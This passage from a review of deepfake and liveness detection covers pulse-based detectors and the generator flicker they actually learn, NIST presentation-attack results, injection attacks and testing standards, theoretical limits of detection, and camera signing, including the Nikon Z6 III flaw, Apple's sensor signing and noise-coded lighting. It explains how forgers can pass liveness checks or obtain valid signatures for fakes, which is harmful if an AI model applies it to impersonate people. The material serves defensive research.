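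Earlier researchers probably missed the driver's pulse in fakes because they used low-quality videos. Compression and noise can hide the pulse in both real and fake footage. When Seibold and colleagues tested older fakes from the FaceForensics++ collection, the correlation between the pulse measured in the fake and the driver's heart rate ranged from −0.23 to 0.91.

How much of the pulse survives depends on how the fake is made. In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) altered videos of 81 people who had worn pulse sensors. The average error in heart rate was 3.1 beats per minute in the real videos, 5.7 after face swapping and 12.5 after motion transfer, which animates a person's face with someone else's movements. The large error after motion transfer means that the pulse of the person shown was mostly lost. The researchers did not compare these videos with the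 pulse of the person who supplied the movements, so some of that pulse may have been present.

The best single measure found for disagreement between the video's pulse and the sensor's ranked a random face swap as more suspicious than a random real video only 66% of the time, compared with 93% for motion transfer. A bank or journalist could not use this measure because they have no sensor on the person in the video.

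### What pulse detectors respond to

Yang and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal features of a pulse-measuring network, without the sensor's data. For face swaps, it ranked fakes correctly 89% of the time. The features may capture the pulse better than the single measure did, but they could also contain other traces of forgery.

Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance*, tested that second possibility on different detectors, using Celeb-DF++, a collection of fakes made with 22 methods. Some are "talking faces", which software animates from a single photograph to match a soundtrack. They have no driver video to supply a pulse, so a heartbeat test should work best on them. The table shows how often each detector ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video; guessing gives 50%.

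| What the detector received | Talking faces | Face swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CHROM signal from the face | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| CHROM signal from the background | 99.8% | 72.0% |
| Face signal, heart-rate frequencies only | 94.3% | 54.7% |
| Face signal, 4–12 hertz only | 99.2% | 79.8% |
| Face signal, frames in random order | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| Pulse signal from RhythmFormer, a specialised network | 86.9% | 50.9% |

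For talking faces, the detectors worked as well on the background, which has no pulse, as on the face. RhythmFormer, which is designed to measure a pulse, did worse than the crude colour signal. Shuffling the frames made the detectors fail, so they were relying on how colours change over time, mostly at rates faster than any heartbeat.

The researchers then altered the signals directly. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share that passed as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. Adding very fast flicker to the real signals made 99.8% of them look fake, and removing fast changes from the fake signals made 97% of them look real. The detectors were meant to detect a capture trace, but they were therefore detecting flicker left by the generator.

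Harraq and Aldwairi looked for the cause of the flicker by making copies of real videos, animating each copy from the video's first frame. With one program, a detector could tell these copies from the originals 93% of the time. This fell to 58% when the program instead rebuilt each frame from that same frame. They suggest that software animating a photograph makes slightly different colour errors in each frame because nothing keeps them consistent. Each group had only 32 to 34 test clips. The flicker was also much stronger in the talking faces than in these copies, so part of it may have another cause.

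These detectors learned to recognise where videos came from, just as the speech detectors had learned to recognise one collection of genuine recordings. One trained on Celeb-DF++ labelled 99.1% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake, but only 1% of real YouTube videos collected in the same way as its training data. Testing a detector on videos also used in its training can hide such weaknesses. A detector based on pulse and lip features scored 93% when real test videos also appeared in its training data, but 63% when the test used new people.

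Harraq and Aldwairi built most of these detectors themselves, so the results do not prove that every published system relies on flicker. DeepFakesON-Phys, the one published system they could run, ranked talking faces correctly 58% of the time, compared with the 99.9% reported for Celeb-DF-v2. They recommend that anyone claiming to detect a pulse repeat the test on the background, with shuffled frames and with real videos from other sources.

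### Does blood flow differ across the face?

Seibold and colleagues propose looking at how the pulse moves across the face instead of averaging it. Blood reaches different patches of skin at slightly different times, which shifts the phase of the pulse signal:

$$\Delta\varphi = 360^\circ \times f\,\Delta t$$

At 72 beats per minute, $f$ is 1.2 hertz, and a delay of 20 milliseconds shifts the phase by about 9 degrees. The delay is only half the time between frames at 25 frames per second, but software can estimate the shift from many frames if the video is clean enough. A fake could have a plausible overall heart rate but the wrong pattern of delays or strengths.

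They trained a neural network on maps of local pulse signals from some of their videos. It ranked fakes above real videos 87% of the time. They call this result preliminary and do not report the controls that Harraq and Aldwairi later recommended. They also acknowledge that the network's decisions are hard to interpret, so it may have used something other than blood flow. Yang and colleagues leave consistency across the face to future work.

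The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) describes earlier detectors that also separated the face into regions, taking pulse signals from both cheeks and the middle of the face, or from the forehead and jaw. A face swap might inherit some of the driver's local pattern along with the overall pulse. The security researcher Bruce Schneier responded to the proposal in *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (2025): "And the AI models will start mimicking that." Seibold and colleagues also expect attackers to try this and plan to add such fakes to their training data.

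### NIST's test of face systems

A pulse can still help detect simpler attacks. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* explains that a printed photo has no pulse and that most masks hide the wearer's. A good video on a good screen can reproduce the filmed person's pulse, so the test catches only poor video replays.

Commercial systems usually combine many signs. The largest public test of them covered here is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 presentation attacks and 21,000 genuine images. The algorithms received only ordinary pictures and videos, so they could not measure depth with a special sensor or ask the person to do anything.

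The test used two error rates from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks a system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects. NIST fixed one rate at 1% and reported the other. The table shows the best still-picture result for each type of impersonation attack. NIST kept the nature of some attacks secret so that developers could not tune their systems to them.

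| Attack | Attacks accepted when 1% of genuine images fail | Genuine images rejected when 1% of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, cropped to hide edges and hands | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Errors increased for every algorithm when cropping hid the edges of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands. The algorithms had evidently been using those clues as well as the face. Against the undisclosed attack type 4, even the best algorithm was only about 8 times as likely to accept a genuine image as to accept an attack, compared with about 200 times for cropped photos.

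These are the best of many results, and they come from different algorithms, so no single product achieves all of them. The zero for silicone masks comes from only 207 pictures, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, even if all 207 were independent. Combining four accurate algorithms improved on the best single one for every type of impersonation attack, and many algorithms did better with video than with a still picture.

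### Why injection avoids these tests

NIST did not test injection attacks. Most liveness tests rely on the assumption that whatever appears in the video was in front of the system's camera, but the contents of an injected video need not have been. If an attacker injects an old recording of the real customer, the skin, pulse and movements are all genuine, so even a perfect test for a living body would accept it.

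ISO/IEC's draft standard on injection divides defences into two groups. Some try to detect or block the injection, for instance by recognising a virtual camera or authenticating the device. Others examine the injected sample for artefacts or check whether it shows the correct response to a request. The draft recommends using both, so that an attacker needs a working injection method as well as a convincing fake.

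The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, tests these defences differently from how NIST tested presentation attacks. A laboratory looks for an attack that works once and then tries to reproduce it, rather than estimating what percentage of attacks will succeed. Carta calls this approach deterministic and adds that no system is invulnerable.

The ISO/IEC draft, which builds on the European specification, has three levels. At the lowest, a developer can assess its own product. The "substantial" level requires at least 10 kinds of fake, 2 injection methods and 25 person-days, while the "high" level requires at least 15 kinds, 3 methods and 30 person-days.

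A successful attack then gets points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access that it required. A total of 30 to 39 counts as substantial and 40 or more as high. Attacks rated above the level of the test don't count against the product, so a product certified as substantial may still be vulnerable to an attack rated high.

Better tools can lower an attack's rating. Developing an attack scores 17 points for time and expertise if it takes several kinds of expert more than 25 days, but 11 if one expert can do it slightly faster. That could reduce the attack's total from 42 to 36 and bring it within the scope of a substantial test, so the product would have to stop it. In Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the testing laboratory iBeta considers this a strength of the method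 because the test can adapt as technology advances. But a certificate covers the attacks that were practical when the laboratory did its work.

The European specification does not test presentation attacks, so a system needs a separate test for those. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, require video identity checks for the European Union's digital identity wallets to detect both injection and presentation attacks. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, services that enrol people for these wallets now need certification of injection detection at the high level, plus an equivalent test for presentation attacks. CEN/TS 18099 is provisional and initially valid for three years. The international standard is planned for 2027, according to the article on iBeta.

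### Random requests and live generators

An old recording can pass a test for skin or a pulse, but it is unlikely to contain the right response to a new, unpredictable request. A system can ask someone to turn their head in a certain sequence of directions or read out a random code. It can also vary a camera setting, such as focus, in a random pattern and check that the video changes to match.

Suppose a system chooses at random among $k$ equally likely requests, and an attacker has a prepared video that answers one of them. The chance of success in $m$ attempts is

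$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^m$$

If the only possible requests are "left, then right" and "right, then left", an attacker with three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. With 100 possible requests, the attacker succeeds only 3% of the time. The ISO/IEC draft therefore recommends a large number of possible requests, since attackers can make their best fakes when they have time to prepare.

This protection does not work against a face swap made during the check. One of the programs that Seibold and colleagues used, DeepFaceLive, is designed to swap faces in real time while keeping the driver's expression and head position. If the check requires a turn to the left, the attacker turns left and the victim's face turns too. The heart rate in the fakes from this program also followed the driver's closely, with a median correlation of 0.89. Such a fake could therefore show a real pulse and respond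 correctly to the request, so a liveness test would correctly detect a living person, but that person would be the attacker rather than the victim.

The researchers applied the program to recorded videos, so they did not measure how often it passes a live check. The ISO/IEC draft, written in April 2025, states that live attacks usually have many visible defects but gives no success rates. It suggests asking for things that generators handle poorly, such as unusual head angles, invented words or an object moved in front of the face. So a simple head turn is weak evidence against a live face swap, but these harder requests may still expose one. How well they work depends on the generator, and a defect common in 2025 may be rare in a newer program.

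Harder requests also cause more failures among genuine users, who may misunderstand them or be unable to move as asked. The ISO/IEC draft gives 15% as an example of a rejection rate too high for a system to pass its evaluation.

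## Must detection fail once a generator matches the real statistics?

The defects that expose today's fakes may disappear as generators improve. If a generator's output became statistically identical to real recordings, no detector could distinguish the two using a recording alone, because every finding would be equally probable for both and the likelihood ratio would always be 1. A near match would also limit how well any detector could work, though less severely. Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters in practice.

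### The limit for a single recording

Total variation, $T$, measures how much two distributions differ. Take any set of possible recordings, such as all those with unusually little noise, and compare the probability that a fake belongs to it with the probability that a genuine recording does. $T$ is the largest difference for any set:

$$T = \max_A \big|P_{\text{fake}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A)\big|$$

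$T$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the first section's invented table of detector scores, 95% of genuine recordings and 5% of fakes score 5 or more, a gap of 90 percentage points. No other grouping of the scores gives a larger gap, so $T$ is 0.9.

The second quantity describes a detector. Lowering the detector's threshold for suspicion makes it flag more fakes but also more genuine recordings. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fakes flagged against the share of genuine recordings flagged. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives an area of 0.5.

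Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

$$\text{area} \le \frac12 + T - \frac{T^2}{2}$$

If $T$ is 0.1, the area cannot exceed 0.595. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of recordings, so if it flags a share $x$ of the genuine ones, it can flag a share of at most $\min(x + T, 1)$ of the fakes. The highest possible curve therefore starts at $T$ and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at $x = 1 - T$. The region above it is a triangle with two sides of length $1-T$, which leaves an area of $1-(1-T)^2/2$ below.

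By the same reasoning, the equal error rate cannot be lower than $(1-T)/2$, which is 45% when $T$ is 0.1. For a detector to catch 90% of fakes while flagging only 1% of genuine recordings, $T$ must be at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues were writing about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions, including those of pictures and sounds. The 2019 paper *Limits of Deepfake Detection* had already treated detection as a statistical testing problem and derived error guarantees.

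Even when $T$ is small, a detector can be certain about some fakes. If a tenth of all fakes contained an unmistakable trace and the rest were indistinguishable from real recordings, $T$ would be 0.1, but a detector could identify that tenth with certainty. However, a forger who could detect the trace would discard those fakes.

### When real and fake pass through the same channel

A channel is anything that alters a recording on its way to the detector, such as compression, resizing, or a loudspeaker and a second microphone. If real and fake recordings pass through the same channel, $T$ cannot increase. If it did, someone with the original files could put them through the channel and separate them better than their original $T$ permits, which is impossible. This result is called the data-processing inequality.

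A social network that compresses every upload in the same way can therefore reduce $T$ or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The same applies to *ReplayDF*, for which researchers played human and synthetic speech through the same equipment. An individual detector may still do better after processing, but only because it missed evidence in the originals.

The argument fails when only the fakes pass through the extra channel. For example, a bank's real customer speaks directly into the phone, while an attacker may play synthetic speech through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker leaves marks that can raise $T$, so even synthetic speech that perfectly matched a human voice might be detectable as a replay.

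How much a channel lowers $T$ depends on the channel. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a limit for random noise. If both kinds of picture receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, then

$$T \le \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the smallest average change, measured over the whole picture, needed to turn one distribution into the other. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows.

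Suppose a generator's trace changes each of a million pixels by 0.01 brightness levels. The total distance across the picture is then $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$. With noise of 2 levels per pixel, $T$ could still be as high as 0.99. If the trace were only 0.002 levels, $T$ could be at most 0.38. A trace can therefore be much weaker than the noise at every pixel and still be detectable across the whole picture, which is also why examiners can detect PRNU.

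Saberi and colleagues derived this limit for watermarked images, then extended the theory to detectors of generated images. They found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to small alterations, and this trade-off worsens as real and generated images grow more alike.

### Evidence from many recordings

The limit for one recording loosens when a verifier has several from the same source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) based their reply to Sadasivan and colleagues on this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. Their example is a Twitter account that might be a bot. One post may reveal almost nothing, but a verifier can examine the account's many posts together.

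A simple model shows how the evidence accumulates. Suppose detector scores for real and fake recordings follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Averaging $n$ independent scores reduces their random variation and increases the separation to $d\sqrt n$. The area under the ROC curve is then $\Phi(d\sqrt{n/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d = 0.2$, this gives:

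| Independent recordings | Separation in standard deviations | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.998 |

More generally, Chakraborty and colleagues show that for any nonzero $T$, a number of samples proportional to $1/T^2$ is enough for reliable detection.

They also claim, wrongly, that the best detector always reaches the upper limit set by Sadasivan and colleagues. In the first row of the table, $T$ is 0.08 and the limit is 0.576, but the best possible area is 0.556. A likelihood-ratio test achieves the full gap of $T$ between the two flagged shares at one threshold, but reaching the limit would require that gap at almost every threshold. The best area lies between $\frac12 + \frac T2$ and the limit. Both bounds approach 1 as $T$ does, so the main conclusion still holds, though detection may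 take more samples. For a $T$ of 0.1 and a target area of 0.9, their formula gives 300 independent samples, while the corrected argument needs about 460 to guarantee that area.

The extra text alone does not explain the improvement in their experiments, where a simple classifier's area under the ROC curve rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two. If 73% had been the best possible result for one text, no detector could have exceeded 96% with two independent texts. So either the one-text classifier failed to use some of the evidence, or the way the researchers built the pairs made the two-text task easier.

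Sadasivan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document are correlated, a teacher can't ask a student for many versions of an essay, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results. The results are compatible because one concerns a single sample and the other a growing number of samples.

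If every pair of scores in the example has a correlation of 0.1, a hundred recordings give an area of 0.67 instead of 0.92, and further recordings barely help. Chakraborty and colleagues cover dependent samples in a second theorem, which requires more samples as the dependence grows.

Independent samples are also hard to find in pictures and speech. A one-minute video has well over a thousand frames, but they share a scene, a camera and a compression setting. A phone call provides many seconds of speech, but all of it comes over one line. An account with hundreds of pictures is better, provided they all have the same origin. If a forger hides one fake among 99 genuine pictures, averaging all the scores in the example gives an area of only 0.51. A journalist with a single leaked recording has no other samples to add.

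### A forger who knows the test

The discussion so far has assumed that fakes come from a fixed distribution. But a forger who knows what the examiner measures can alter each fake in response, as the attacks and defences around the triangle test showed. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) uses game theory to find the best strategy for each side and so escape this "cat and mouse loop".

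In their game, a defender must decide whether a sequence of values, such as the brightness of successive pixels, came from a genuine source. The forger may alter a sequence from another source, up to a fixed average distortion. The defender must keep false alarms below a set rate and may use only the histogram, which records how often each value occurs.

For long sequences, the defender's best rule, whatever the forger does, is to accept a sequence if its histogram is close enough to that of genuine samples. The permitted false-alarm rate determines how close it must be. The forger's best response is to bring the histogram as close to the genuine one as the distortion limit allows.

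Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, calculate how much distortion the forger needs. The answer is the earth mover distance, so called because it treats each histogram as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_S \sum_{i,j} S(i,j)\,d(i,j)$$

Here $S(i,j)$ is the share of samples that the forger changes from value $i$ to value $j$, and $d(i,j)$ is the distortion this causes. A forger allowed at least this much distortion can defeat any test based on the histogram, however long the sequence is.

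Suppose a genuine source produces ones 60% of the time and a fake source 50% of the time. The forger can match the genuine rate by changing only a tenth of the samples from zero to one. Random errors in a tenth of the samples would not help the forger, because the share of ones would stay at 50%. A test can therefore withstand a great deal of accidental damage and still fail against a small deliberate change. More data helps the test cope with random errors but not with the deliberate change.

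The restriction to histograms matters for real media because a forger can give a picture a perfect brightness histogram without reproducing the correlations that demosaicing leaves between neighbouring pixels. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, write that the results extend easily to more complex statistics. But matching those statistics too can only increase the distortion a forger must introduce, and too much distortion would spoil the picture.

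Tondi and colleagues also let the forger alter genuine recordings, for instance to remove one camera's fingerprint and implant another's. They found an attack strategy that is the best choice for long sequences whatever the defender does, and it requires no knowledge of the two sources. In their analysis, the defender still uses only the histogram.

### What the forger cannot know

A verifier with private information can escape the limit for a single recording without needing more recordings. Imagine a generator whose pictures perfectly match the distribution of all photographs. For someone who sees only the picture, $T$ is zero. But a verifier who has the PRNU fingerprint $K$ of the phone that supposedly took it can compare the picture with that fingerprint. The relevant difference is then

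$$T_K = \text{average over } K \text{ of } \max_A\big|P_{\text{fake}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A\mid K)\big|$$

The generator matches the statistics of photographs in general, but not those of photographs from this one phone. In the 2009 test on Flickr pictures, a camera's fingerprint matched 97.6% of that camera's pictures and almost none from other cameras. If the fingerprint matched generated pictures as rarely as it matches photographs from other cameras, $T_K$ would be at least 0.976. The false matches with ChatGPT and Firefly pictures show that generated pictures don't always match that rarely.

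The advantage disappears if the forger can learn $K$, as anyone can from enough public photographs. Having more data than the forger is not enough. In one variant of Barni and Tondi's 2013 game, the forger receives only part of the defender's training data. As the sequences grow, that part becomes long enough to reveal the genuine histogram, and the forger can disguise exactly the same sources as before. The defender needs information missing from the forger's samples, such as the fine sensor detail that JPEG compression removes from public photographs.

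A random request to a caller is also private information, but only until the verifier makes it.

### How close are present generators?

Nobody can measure $T$ directly for photographs or speech, because almost every recording is unique and the number of possible recordings is enormous. But a detector with an equal error rate of $e$ implies that $T$ is at least $1-2e$. One leading ASVspoof 5 detector has an equal error rate of 3.3%, so $T$ is at least 0.93.

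But this is the difference between two collections of images, and it may have little to do with synthesis. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that real and generated images collected separately also differ in content, format and resolution. Some researchers therefore pair each real training image with a generated one that has matching content.

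Results on generators a detector wasn't trained on are better evidence that generators still leave traces, since the detector can't have memorised their peculiarities. In *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) remove correlated patterns from the noise residual before training. These patterns are specific to individual sources and keep the detector from learning more general clues. Training on the filtered residuals improved detection by 12.6% on average over training on the original images.

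The evidence that $T$ falls as models improve is limited. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small language models on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate $T$ exactly, and found that $T$ fell as the models grew. For GPT-2, they sorted all the words and word fragments into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in human and generated text. These estimates also fell with model size. But grouping is a channel, which can reduce $T$ but not increase it, so the difference between the full texts could have remained large.

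A similar problem affects *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), which proposes a limit on $T$ based on the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the averages and correlations of features that a neural network extracts from real and generated pictures. Even if the limit holds for those features, it may not hold for the pictures themselves, because extracting the features discards information. A faint pattern across millions of pixels might hardly affect FID and still identify a picture as generated.

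A generative adversarial network (GAN) teaches a generator to match real data by training it against a detector, a second network called the discriminator that tries to tell generated samples from real ones. In theory, with unlimited data and perfect training, the process ends when the discriminator can only guess, and $T$ is then zero.

In practice, GANs still leave traces. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trains detectors on fakes from SRGAN, an image-restoration network trained in this way, because its traces complement those of autoencoders. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* argues that diffusion models, which refine a picture in many small steps, match real data better than GANs and leave fewer structured artefacts. If so, training against a discriminator has not been the most effective way to remove traces. The speech codecs EnCodec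 and DAC were also trained partly against discriminators, yet speech detectors learn their traces so well that they mistake compressed human voices for fakes.

A discriminator can correct only the differences it detects. Its size and training data are limited, and a later detector may examine features it misses. The generator's design also restricts what it can produce. For instance, upsampling leaves regular patterns in the output.

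A forger could instead train a network to fool forensic detectors, as *SpoC* showed. But fooling one detector does not mean that $T$ is zero, because the alterations may leave their own traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector trained on the output of six watermark-removal methods ranked altered images above unaltered ones 99.8% of the time. A verifier facing a new method would lack the training examples this detector had.

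## What can a verifier check besides the recording's own traces?

A generator can learn from any public recording, but some checks rely on information that those recordings don't reveal, or on records kept elsewhere. A camera can sign each picture with a secret key, a venue can make its lights flicker in a secret pattern, and an examiner can compare the mains hum in a recording with a log of the power grid's frequency.

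### How a camera signs a picture

A provenance signature is a cryptographic signature that vouches for a record of where a file came from and how people edited it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of such a record. In a camera, they fit together as follows:

1. The camera writes a list of statements, called assertions. One must describe what happened to the file, such as "created". Another must contain a hash, a short number that software computes from the picture's data. Others can give the time or the camera's settings.
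2. The camera combines these into a "claim" and signs it with a private key.
3. It attaches a certificate, in which an approved authority confirms whose key it is.
4. A trusted online service adds a time-stamp. If the camera is offline, this can happen later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

To check the picture, software computes the hash again. If anyone has changed the data since the camera signed it, even by one bit, the new hash won't match the original. The software then checks the signature with a public key and should also confirm that nobody has revoked the certificate. An editing program that supports the standard signs the new version and includes the earlier record in its history.

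PRNU leaks through a camera's pictures, but no known practical method can recover a well-implemented private key from signed files, however many are available.

C2PA says its credentials show only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a trusted list. The signature doesn't make the signer's statements true, and a photographer can still stage a scene or give a genuine picture a false caption.

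Many pictures also lose their credentials on the way to the viewer. When a social network resizes or recompresses an upload, the data changes and the old hash no longer matches. Many platforms also remove the credentials. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credentials online and find it again through an invisible watermark or a "fingerprint", a summary of what the picture looks like. Since different pictures can have similar fingerprints, C2PA recommends that a person review any fingerprint match.

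A missing signature is very weak evidence of a fake. Suppose 1% of genuine photographs and 1 in 100,000 fakes reach a journalist with a valid signature (both figures are invented). A valid signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of "genuine", while a missing one has a ratio of 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way. The first ratio depends on how often forgers get a camera to sign a fake, since guessing a signature is practically impossible.

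Signing can also help people whose genuine footage others dismiss as fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building such tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were claiming that real footage from Syria was false.

### The Nikon case

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, mainly for news organisations and other professionals who need people to trust their pictures. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

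The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines a new shot with an earlier raw file. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, the camera didn't check whether the earlier file was authentic. Horshack first obtained a signature for a photograph taken with a camera that had no certificate, and later for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) says the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen. The fake entered behind the sensor, in effect an injection attack on the camera, and received a cryptographically valid signature.

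Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This also hurt honest photographers, because Nikon said they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of provenance.

Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem. Cameras that already had a certificate could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Common checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. The pictures failed when that check was switched on. Signing therefore depends on the makers of checking software as well as on camera makers.

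More than one company has this problem. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

### Signing at the sensor

A camera can reduce this risk by signing the data before most of its software handles it. Apple (2026) does this in Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone signs the sensor's data at the moment of capture to produce a "digital negative". If the owner wants a verified picture, the phone uploads the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which demosaic, tone-map and compress it. Apple then signs the finished picture. Outside experts can inspect the servers' software to confirm that it doesn't alter the scene.

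The phone also establishes when the owner took the picture. It collects a signed time-stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after the shot. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's guarantee that the capture happened between the two. The earlier stamp prevents a forger from passing off an old capture as new, and the later one prevents them from passing off a new capture as old.

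An attack like the one on Nikon's camera should be harder with Apple's system, because a fake would have to enter before the sensor data is signed. Apple still expects some failures and can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor.

The two approaches also differ in privacy. Apple argues that C2PA credentials can put photographers in dangerous places at risk by tying a picture to a device or person. Pictures from Apple's own system carry the company's signature instead, so the public can't tell who took them or whether two came from the same phone. But InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers object that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Photographers also have to rely on one company to develop, sign and, if necessary, revoke their evidence.

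### A signed photograph of a screen

The developers also objected that someone can photograph a screen. Even if the camera has no flaw, the signature will be genuine, like the capture traces in any recapture, and a time-stamp will show only when the screen was photographed. A forger may even prefer a signing camera, because a viewer could mistake its signature for proof that the event took place.

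A verifier can check depth information that the camera records at capture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records such information, which can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, it covers only still pictures. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now use the service. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year. Photographers can issue a limited number of verification reports for free and choose most of what each report reveals.

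One way to measure depth is to compare two viewpoints a small distance $b$ apart. An object at distance $Z$ shifts between the two views by

$$d = \frac{fb}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose $b$ is 1 centimetre and $f$ is 3,000. A person 2 metres away shifts by 15 pixels and a wall 4 metres away by 7.5, so the scene clearly has depth. A tablet facing the camera from half a metre away shifts by 60 pixels everywhere, whatever it displays.

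Depth is harder to check in distant scenes. Mountains 1 and 2 kilometres away shift by 0.03 and 0.015 pixels, so a genuine landscape looks as flat as a photographed document. A large projection 30 metres away shifts by 1 pixel everywhere, and the camera would have to detect that shift to tell the projection from a landscape. Depth can therefore help expose a photo of a nearby screen, but not a staged scene with real people and objects. Sony states that its reports verify how someone created a photo, not whether the photo shows what people claim.

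### Lights with a secret flicker

Organisers of a speech or interview can control the lights, even if they can't control every camera in the audience. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, vary a lamp's brightness very slightly, in a random-looking pattern that only the verifier knows. Any camera that films the scene records this pattern, without needing special hardware or its owner's cooperation.

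For one pixel of a motionless scene, the brightness at time $t$ is

$$y(t) = \big(l + c(t)\big)\,r + n(t)$$

Here $l$ is the lamp's average brightness, $c(t)$ the secret code, $r$ the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera through that pixel, and $n(t)$ noise. A verifier who knows the code can estimate $r$ as

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_t c(t)\,y(t)}{\sum_t c(t)^2}$$

This has the same form as the estimate of a camera's PRNU, and the noise averages out in the same way. Suppose the code changes a well-lit pixel by about 0.5 brightness levels and the noise is 2 levels. A single frame is too noisy to be useful. Over 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames per second, the error in $\hat r$ falls to about 19%. Averaging blocks of four pixels reduces it to about 9%, if their noise is independent.

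Repeating the calculation across the frame produces a "code image", which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were lighting it. An object added to the video usually doesn't flicker with the lamp, so it appears black. It also doesn't cast the shadow it should. If each lamp has a different code, the verifier gets a code image for each lamp, and a convincing fake needs the right light and shadows in all of them.

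The code also lets a verifier check a video's timing. Software averages the whole frame, then slides the known code along the video until the two match. If a passage is missing, the matching time jumps. In one test, Michael and colleagues edited an interview so that the speaker, who was worried about fake videos in political campaigns, seemed to encourage them. The code showed, without an original recording for comparison, that the answers were recorded during a sound check, before the interviewer asked the questions.

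The researchers tested the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a conference room and an outdoor scene. At a public event, none of the more than 100 people present noticed the flicker. Computer screens can serve as coded lights without modification, and the researchers also adapted an LED lamp costing less than $50. Timing checks still worked after the compression used by popular video sites.

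Whether people notice the flicker depends on its design. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes a related system that alternates between two mixtures of coloured light. Participants noticed its flicker 9% of the time, compared with 99% for white light that dimmed by 3%.

Some conditions make the method unreliable. Sunlight adds photon noise, which was strong enough in the outdoor test to make matching the whole frame fail. The researchers recovered the timing from shaded areas instead. Fast movement, very heavy compression, and dark or overexposed areas can also leave too little of the code to measure.

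One kind of edit is especially hard to detect. If a forger multiplies a pixel's brightness by a constant $a$, the result is

$$a\,y(t) = \big(l + c(t)\big)(ar) + a\,n(t)$$

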